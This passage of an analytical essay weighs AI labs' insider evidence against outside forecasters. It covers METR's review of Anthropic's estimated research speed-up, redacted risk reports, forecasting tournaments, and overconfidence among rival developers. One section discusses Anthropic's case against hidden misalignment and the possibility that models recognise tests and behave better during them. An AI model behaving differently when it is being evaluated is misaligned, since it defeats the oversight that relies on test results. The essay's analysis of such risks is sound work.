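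According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including unreleased models raised the estimated speedup only slightly, from about 1.7 to 1.9. They matter more for interpreting it, because the newer internal models make a lasting change more likely. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. If the change lasts, the next two years should bring about four years' worth of progress at the old rate, rather than two.

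METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate.

Other internal figures are much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. In informal Slack polls, the average estimate from staff was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

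Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twelvefold gain for researchers is compatible with a doubling of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If computing power provided between a third and a half of the earlier progress and its growth has not sped up, methods must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If that matters as much as their labour, speeding up the improvement of methods by some factor requires speeding up labour by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the required speed-up in labour at 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 because good ideas become harder to find.

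The match with the polls is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on how much labour matters. On Cotra's assumption, researchers would need to work about 6 times as fast to improve methods 2.5 times as fast. They would need to work only 4 times as fast if labour mattered twice as much as computing power, but 16 times as fast if it mattered half as much. People also judge their own productivity badly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned an earlier claim of a fourfold gain.

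Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered and publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

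### What the risk reports left out

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of catastrophic risk. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR noted in its updated review that this argument relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

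In its original review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The company had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the company that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

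The August report raised the opposite problem, since the private version contained a warning that the public one lacked. In the public version, as Brinsa reports, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

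The public statement matched the central estimate but could easily mislead. An insider whose estimate was centred on 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.3, would put the chance that the true factor is above 2 at 46%. A reader who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean about 1.5, with the same uncertainty, would put that chance at 5%.

This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities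 filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

METR's review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about thirty-two weeks. So the same delay leaves outsiders further behind as research speeds up.

Reviewers sometimes see little more than the company's own argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. For a new model in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic gave it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests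 of its own over ten working days. An evaluator that relies on a lab's data will share any errors in that data, so its agreement with the lab is weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be.

### Should insiders' evidence dominate?

The best argument for giving insiders' judgment most of the weight is that their evidence changes the minds of people who see it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, and people inside the labs had been saying for some time that what they knew was alarming. An outsider who ignored them because they couldn't publish their evidence would have underestimated how fast AI was improving.

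This argument seems right about current abilities and the pace of research. A late entrant with no comparable data should largely adopt the leading labs' estimates, after allowing for their reasons to exaggerate or reassure. It has much less reason to adopt their opinion on whether a far more capable system would be safe.

Even the evidence about speed is hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Someone who saw all the data would therefore still need good judgment, which access to a lab doesn't provide.

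Evidence about a model's intentions is even harder to assess. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (roughly, harmful aims that they hold in most situations) that has gone unnoticed. It gives four reasons: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. The report says that each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

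Four moderate reasons add up to a strong one only if they are unlikely to all fail together. Suppose each reason would cut the odds of hidden misalignment by two-thirds. Starting from even odds, four independent reasons would reduce the chance to about 1%. If all four depended on the same assumption, for instance that models do not recognise tests and behave better in them, they might count as only one, and the chance would be 25%. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. More data of the same kind would not remove either problem.

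### What insiders concluded in 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). By 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company.

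Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories thought no lab could realistically slow down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that pacing development was in everyone's interest. The company's own statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was more tentative. It said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to control the pace.

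Pachocki published "An Alien Mind" in September. OpenAI's internal results are part of why he expects AI to begin improving itself within a few years. In passages that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. But he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness, and thinks that racing ahead at all costs seems absurd given the stakes.

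Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" the same month. His first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic also committed that month to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices.

These warnings deserve more weight than reassurance from the same people would, because employees and executives usually profit when their companies grow. This reason is weaker for executives of leading labs, who might benefit from a slowdown that kept competitors behind them. The signatures are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because employees of the same few companies probably make many of the same errors.

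The insiders agree more about speed than about what to do. Pachocki sees both the danger and a reason to keep building, and Anthropic was not broadly slowing its development in August even though it had raised its estimate of misalignment risk. A late entrant would need to know why Anthropic held back Model 2 before treating that decision as a warning.

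## How much weight outside forecasters and researchers deserve

People who decide that a technology is too dangerous to build rarely acquire the means to build it, so Bostrom and colleagues worry that a vote among only those able to build it would lean towards going ahead. This selection effect is also a good reason to listen to people outside the labs, even though they have much less information.

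### How builders come to be optimists

Suppose ten people independently estimate the value of an initiative whose true value is −0.5. Their estimates have noise of 1 and no bias as a group. The five with the highest estimates, the builders, then acquire the means to act. The builders' estimates average about +0.24, which is 0.74 too high, while the other five average −1.24. A majority of the builders would wrongly approve the initiative 64% of the time, compared with 5% for a majority of all ten.

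Someone who knew that half the group had dropped out could subtract 0.74 from the builders' average. If the five builders were the most hopeful of fifty people, the correction would be 1.7. But people who decide against building something rarely announce it, so the right correction is hard to know.

Builders also learn from building. Suppose each of the five later receives new evidence with noise of 0.5 and weights it properly. The original opinion then counts for a fifth of the new estimate, the average overestimate falls to 0.15, and the builders' average drops to −0.35. The selection effect should therefore be weakest on questions that building helps to answer. Leading labs have learned a lot about current models and little about far more powerful ones, so their founders have probably kept more of their original optimism about the more powerful ones.

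Outsiders can be a selected group too. People who spend their careers studying AI catastrophe presumably thought it fairly likely before they started, so a poll of them alone could be as misleading as a poll of the builders.

### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and colleagues consider widening the electorate to include either everybody competent enough to judge the initiative or everybody it would affect. If two of three capable actors want to go ahead, but nearly all of the millions of people affected think the initiative is harmful, it might seem wrong to let the three decide.

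Bostrom and colleagues also give an argument for narrowing the group whose judgments count. Suppose five countries could each carry out a geoengineering project, and four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting the fifth country influence the others seems unfair when it won't make the same sacrifice, and excluding it might encourage countries to accept such votes. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open, but note that capable actors are relatively easy to identify.

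The two reasons for widening the vote support including different people. Competent outsiders can improve the estimate of V. People who would be affected may know nothing special about V, but they have a claim to be consulted because they would bear the harm. Teige (2026) argues in *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* that a company should supply evidence and expertise, while accountable public institutions should decide which risks society accepts. The four countries could similarly use the fifth's data but deny it a vote.

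Giving outsiders a vote won't always make a decision more cautious. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote including outsiders might have supported the leak.

### The 2022 tournament

Adding outsiders improves an estimate only if they can judge the risk reasonably well. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in relevant fields or "superforecasters", people with good records in short-term forecasting. They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, and were rewarded for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

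The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups were further apart on AI than on the other risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion.

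Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. Commenters on the announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange-sounding arguments.

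The wording of questions can matter too. In a separate survey, members of the public gave risk estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees thought tournament participants were less susceptible to this, which seems likely. But even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38%.

### Checking the forecasts against events

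By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
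| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

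The experts' advantage may also come partly from a general tendency to expect progress. Both groups overestimated green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

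The results so far also don't show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate of extinction risk, because participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly. Forecasting skill may still matter for judging long-term risk, since 38 questions are a small sample and many concerned slow trends or unlikely events.

They do support using a panel rather than a favourite forecaster. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, so the participants' errors must have been partly independent. But it did not clearly beat a simple rule that current trends would continue. Groups can also share a bias. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms, in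 which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions. In its survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. On this question, at least, superforecasters are no longer less worried than experts.

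The panel has continued to underestimate the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May about the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

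Todd, a writer on AI who is also a member of the panel, found the same pattern more widely. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, while AI researchers did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

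That result counts against dismissing company leaders' predictions as hype. But it concerns how fast AI improves, and leaders have different incentives when they discuss whether their products are safe. A chief executive can attract investment by saying that AI will soon be very powerful, but not by saying that it will soon be out of control.

The panel has already begun to adjust its forecasts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, its superforecasters and experts raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the average increase was 0.39 points for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts. If outsiders correct for the panel's past errors by adding a fixed amount to every forecast of progress, they could now overcorrect.

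Some of the panel's longer-range answers also need careful reading. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. But panelists were asked when most of them would agree that such a system existed, so their answers are partly predictions of other panelists' opinions. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its report on an earlier question after critics pointed out a similar problem.

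### What happens when outsiders see inside evidence

The AI Futures Project shortened some of its forecasts in April 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had barely changed.

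METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Even Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They named METR's report as the biggest influence on their forecasts. From it they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Under even their boldest model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%.

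Others besides the AI Futures Project expected very fast progress. Later that month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

The AI Futures Project's revision shows how much outsiders had been missing about research speed, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, the AI Futures Project has probably made the same mistake, so anyone combining the two should count that evidence only once.

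Some of the evidence was already public. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent outside researcher, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders may therefore have underestimated the pace partly because they didn't believe what a company said about itself until METR checked it.

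Outside judgment still mattered after the evidence came out. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of estimating a date from that evidence. Extending recent trends gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while their own detailed model, restricted to cases that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. These estimates span well over a year despite using much the same information, and nothing in Anthropic's records determines which method is right.

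A lab's evidence about the speed of AI progress can also change an outsider's estimate of catastrophic risk without changing their views on safety. The panel's median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If these are the only two possibilities, an outsider who thinks rapid progress is 30% likely should put the overall risk at 4.4%. If the lab's evidence raises that 30% to 80%, the risk becomes 8.4%. It is sensible for the outsider to accept the lab's information about speed while keeping an independent view of the consequences.

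### Less to gain, but biases of their own

Outsiders' main advantage is that they usually have less to gain from building quickly. An independent forecaster doesn't lose much money if a government delays a model. This matters most when the evidence is weak, because a hopeful executive can then more easily believe what is convenient.

Outsiders have reputations and funding to protect. A researcher who has warned of disaster for years may find reassuring evidence hard to accept, and a superforecaster who has done well by betting against dramatic change may dismiss a real exception. The AI Futures Project became known for a scenario in which AI transforms the world in 2027, so it has a stake in forecasts of rapid progress. Yet it also published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed the scenario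 predicted, an estimate later revised to about 75%.

A forecaster's good record on one subject may not carry over to another, so someone who was right about chatbots could easily be wrong about whether governments will respond to a warning. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that well-known AI forecasters have done much better on technology than on politics, economics or culture. For example, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots and then agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions failed.

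AI systems could soon supply outside forecasts cheaply. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to find out how well they handle conditional ones, such as how a slowdown would change the chance of catastrophe. A lab could let such a system read evidence that it would never show a human outsider, but if the lab had also built the system, the forecasts would not be fully independent.

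### Weights for each part of the risk

The weight outsiders deserve depends on the question, because their disadvantage varies so much. If a panel of outsiders typically makes errors r times as large as a leading lab's, and the errors are independent and unbiased, the panel should get a weight of 1/(1 + r²). The values of r below are rough judgments based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

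| Part of the estimate | Panel's error compared with the lab's | Weight on the panel | Most useful outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What current models can do | 3 times | 10% | Independent testers |
| How current models tend to behave | 2 times | 20% | Researchers who study misbehaviour |
| How fast models are improving | 3 times | 10% | Forecasters who follow technical trends |
| How much stronger systems will behave | About equal | 50% | Alignment researchers |
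| How society will respond | 0.8 times | 61% | Specialists in politics, and superforecasters |

The weights in the first three rows would be lower if the outsiders mostly repeated what the lab had published. A panel whose errors are three times as large as the lab's deserves no weight once the correlation between the two sets of errors reaches one third. An outside tester who finds something the lab missed is therefore much more useful than another reader of the lab's reports.

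In the fourth row, correlation leaves the weights equal but makes the second opinion less useful. At a correlation of 0.8, which is possible if everyone relies on the same few alignment experiments, the combined estimate would have only about 5% less noise than either source alone.

Commercial bias in a lab's estimates would justify giving outsiders more weight. If the lab's bias were as large as its noise, counting the squared bias as part of its error would raise the panel's weight from 10% to 18%, or from 50% to 67%. Bias in the panel would reduce its weight, so a panel made up only of people who already campaign against AI development shouldn't get this increase.

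In the earlier example, a lab puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and outsiders put it at 10%. If they disagree only about what current models can do, the log-odds pool with a 10% weight on the outsiders gives about 1.3%. If they disagree only about how systems much stronger than today's will behave, the equal weights used before, which gave 3.2%, are about right. The panel should publish its estimate for each part as well as the total, so that others can tell which weight applies.

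## Why each developer can believe it is the best informed

A weighted average settles a disagreement only if the actors agree on the weights. Each of several leading labs could believe that it knows more than its rivals and deserves the most weight. They could believe this without being foolish or dishonest, because each lab sees all of its own evidence and only part of anyone else's.

### An argument every lab can make

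A developer might reason as follows:

1. We have evidence about the risk that our rivals lack.
2. They have no important evidence that we lack.
3. We judge the evidence at least as well as they do.
4. So they should defer to us.

A lab can confirm that it knows things its rivals don't by looking at its own training records, test results and incident reports, which nobody outside has seen. It can't confirm that its rivals know less overall, because any evidence to the contrary is in what they have kept secret.

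Suppose three labs have each made 100 findings about the risk and published 20 of them. Each lab sees 100 findings of its own and 20 from each rival, so it seems to be five times as well informed as either rival. A lab could correct for this by assuming that its rivals have also published only about a fifth of their findings.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a similar correction in 1939, after noticing that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it uses, which could make an enormous explosion possible. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments and could release the same information. In late 2023, OpenAI's rivals would likewise have needed to allow for the possibility that OpenAI had unpublished results on reasoning models.

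### Overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you really did. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate.

Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 quizzes of ten questions each. Each participant estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Relative to the other person, they rated themselves 0.48 points too high on easy quizzes and 1.36 points too low on hard ones, so people don't always think they are better than others.

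Moore and Healy attribute both results to people knowing little about their own performance and even less about anyone else's. Someone who does unexpectedly well on a quiz will credit partly the quiz and partly themselves, so they will guess that others did less well. The same could happen to labs. Suppose every lab expects to make 10 important findings in a year, but all make 30 because the new models are easier to study. If each lab thinks its own luck or skill is as likely an explanation as easier models, it will guess that its rivals made about 20. Every lab will then believe it is about 10 findings ahead, though none has reasoned badly. If they had all made only 4, each would guess that its rivals had made about 7.

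Experience may not help much. The participants learned both scores after every quiz, but their overplacement did not shrink over the 18 rounds.

It is unclear which of these cases applies to AI developers. Judging whether a future system will be safe is very hard, which suggests that they would underrate themselves. *Overconfidence*, a review of the research, reports the same pattern in decisions to enter a market. People rank themselves too high against competitors in easy markets and too low in hard ones, where too few enter. But the founders of AI companies are the people who entered despite the difficulty. A lab may also judge its standing by work it does well, such as improving test scores, and assume that it is equally good at judging danger.

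Overprecision is more consistent. Moore and Healy's participants were on average 90.5% sure that their ranges contained the score, but only 73.1% of the ranges did. In earlier studies, ranges meant to contain the answer 90% of the time did so less than half the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes later research by Albert Mannes and Don Moore that also found overprecision to be common and robust.

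If errors are roughly normal, the quiz result means that people overstated their precision by a factor of about 2.3, and the earlier studies imply a factor of 6 or more. Participants did better when they knew more. Their ranges contained the score 55% of the time before they took a quiz and 86% afterwards. A lab might therefore be fairly realistic about its current models and far too sure about systems it hasn't built.

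The third premise, about judgment, has a further problem, the bias blind spot, which is people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a database of replications, covers the original 2002 study by Pronin, Lin and Ross and a 2021 replication. In the replication, participants rated themselves as less prone to bias than other people by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The entry records the outcome as mixed because participants also thought they had fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, by about a third of a standard deviation, which the original study had not found.

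One explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, where it is hard to see, but judge others by what they do. A lab's staff can easily see that a rival would profit from a launch. They know their own company would profit from one too, but they also remember the careful meetings in which they decided their own launch was safe.

### Where a prior comes from

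Two labs could share all their evidence and still disagree because one started out more hopeful. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) argues that a lab needs a special reason to prefer its own starting point.

Hanson imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. They attribute their disagreement to different priors. If each could just as easily have had the other's prior, whether or not the universe is finite, then which prior an astronomer has is no evidence about the universe, and neither has grounds to favour their own.

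To make this exact, Hanson asks you to imagine yourself before you had a prior, when you did not know which priors you and others would receive. Your actual prior should match what this earlier self would believe after learning how they all turned out. If pᵢ is your prior for an event E, and qᵢ is the earlier self's probability, the condition is

qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E).

The left side includes everyone's priors, while the right side includes only yours. To satisfy the condition while disagreeing with others, you must believe that your prior tracks the truth and that theirs add no further information. Hanson doubts that ordinary accounts of where beliefs come from can support this. For example, if there were a gene for optimism, you might inherit it and your sister might not, but that wouldn't affect whether optimism was justified.

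Suppose one lab's founders initially put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and another's put it at 30%. The first lab can't defend its 5% merely by saying that it started there. If its founders had studied something the others hadn't, that would be evidence they could share, and the second lab could take it into account too. The origin of a prior can also be a reason to doubt it. AI founders, for example, are optimistic partly because optimists are more likely to start AI companies.

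*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a blog post about Hanson's paper, describes the argument as worth careful thought but "not clearly right". One difficulty is that any account of how priors arise depends on beliefs that began with some prior. Even if Hanson is correct, the argument doesn't determine where between 5% and 30% the two labs should agree.

### What developers have said about themselves

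In their founding statements, the labs mostly claim better motives, not better information. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that could focus on benefiting people because it did not need to make money. It wanted to become a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. It listed some very accomplished researchers but did not claim to have better evidence about the danger.

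OpenAI's founders were blunter in private. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). According to Tom's Hardware, Musk complained in 2016 of the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Fortune (2026) reported that when Musk testified against OpenAI in April 2026, he traced its founding to Google's co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist".

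OpenAI's founders soon distrusted one another as well. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the company structure under discussion could let him become a dictator. They told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgment because they didn't understand what he wanted. They also admitted that the prospect of money had influenced their decisions, so people can sometimes recognize their own biases despite the bias blind spot.

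In its Charter, a later statement of its principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Such a commitment is rare, but it applies only to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and the Charter doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI to decide which projects qualify.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the clearest claim about information. Anthropic argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concluded that researchers needed frontier models, in an institution that would put safety first. *The Checklist*, written from inside the company, also says that Anthropic's safety work depends heavily on access to frontier technology. Such access is a good reason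 to think that Anthropic knows more than people without it, but not that it knows more than OpenAI or Google. Anthropic also conceded that its own work might have biased its expectation of rapid progress and huge effects.

Musk's company xAI made a claim about judgment. In its founding announcement, xAI (2023) said its goal was to understand the universe and listed its team's technical achievements. Musk argued that an AI with this goal would favour humanity because humanity is interesting, and called the idea "the best thing that I can come up with" for safety, according to Business Standard. This theory of how to make AI safe had no new evidence behind it. According to TIME, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had already warned that another major developer would probably increase competitive pressure.

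Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever now runs, says it has a better team and better incentives, since its business model protects its work from short-term commercial pressure. It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, which would require very good judgment about how dangerous its systems are.

None of these companies asked its rivals to defer to its estimates, and a new company could hardly claim better evidence before it had any models. The four-step argument therefore goes further than anything the companies wrote. But a company that distrusts its rivals' motives will discount their estimates, much as it would if it thought those rivals were badly informed.

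OpenAI now makes more modest claims about itself. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that AI labs alone should not make the key decisions about AI, and that no lab can ensure a good future by itself. He also says that OpenAI's early worry about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was misplaced. A lab that once misjudged the danger of its own model could do so again, by either overestimating or underestimating it.

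### What it costs when every lab favours itself

Suppose three labs are equally good at estimating V, but each believes it is four times as precise as either rival. They exchange honest estimates, and each calculates a weighted average in which its own estimate counts four times and the others count once. If a lab's original estimate is x and the average of all three is m, its new estimate is

(4x + the other two) / 6 = (3x + 3m) / 6 = (x + m) / 2.

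Each lab moves halfway to the average, so exchanging estimates halves their disagreement instead of ending it.

| | First estimate | After the exchange | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Lab B | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Lab C | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

Lab A still wants to go ahead, and it can honestly say that it has taken its rivals' opinions into account. Exchanging estimates again wouldn't help, because the new figures contain no new evidence. Each lab could have calculated those figures from the first set if it knew how much weight each rival gave its own estimate.

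The factor of four is invented, but it is within the range that research on overprecision suggests. If labs overstated only their own precision, by the factor of 2.3 seen in the quizzes, about 30% of their disagreement would remain. With a factor of six, 63% would remain.

When each lab has noise of 1 and acts on any final estimate above zero, the chances are as follows.

| What the three labs do | Somebody acts when V = −1 | Nobody acts when V = +1 |
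|---|---|---|
| Rely on their own estimates | 40% | 0.4% |
| Exchange estimates, each counting its own four times | 18% | 1% |
| Exchange estimates and weight them equally | 4% | 4% |

Talking is clearly worthwhile even when every lab overrates itself, but the chance of a harmful launch is still more than four times what it would be with equal weights.

### When one lab really is the best informed

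Lab A might be right that it is four times as precise as each of the others. If so, +0.2 would be the best estimate and all three labs should adopt it. Weighting the labs equally would be a mistake, and would stop an initiative that was probably worthwhile.

Lab A's best estimate therefore depends on how sure it is of its advantage. If the alternative is that all three labs are equally precise, the estimate is above zero only if Lab A is more than two-thirds sure that it is four times as precise. Its secret files can't justify that much confidence, because Labs B and C have secret files too and at most one of the three can be right about having the advantage.

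A developer that believes it is the best informed needs grounds that don't depend on its opinion of itself or of the disputed initiative. Past predictions could provide them, if somebody scores every lab on the same questions. So could the judgment of an evaluator that has seen inside several labs, as METR did in early 2026. Such an evaluator could tell the companies which of them had the best evidence on a question without revealing the evidence. People who have worked at more than one lab can also compare them, though their knowledge of a former employer soon goes out of date.

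A lab could also test the second premise directly by giving a dated list of its findings to an outsider for safekeeping. Suppose its rivals later disclose twenty findings that they had made by that date, and fifteen were already on the list. The lab probably knew about three quarters of what its rivals knew, which means the rivals had a good deal of evidence that the lab lacked. Even if all twenty were on the list, the lab could easily have been missing a tenth of its rivals' findings. The real gap could be larger, because companies have the most reason to hide their most valuable discoveries.

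## Measuring judgment by past predictions

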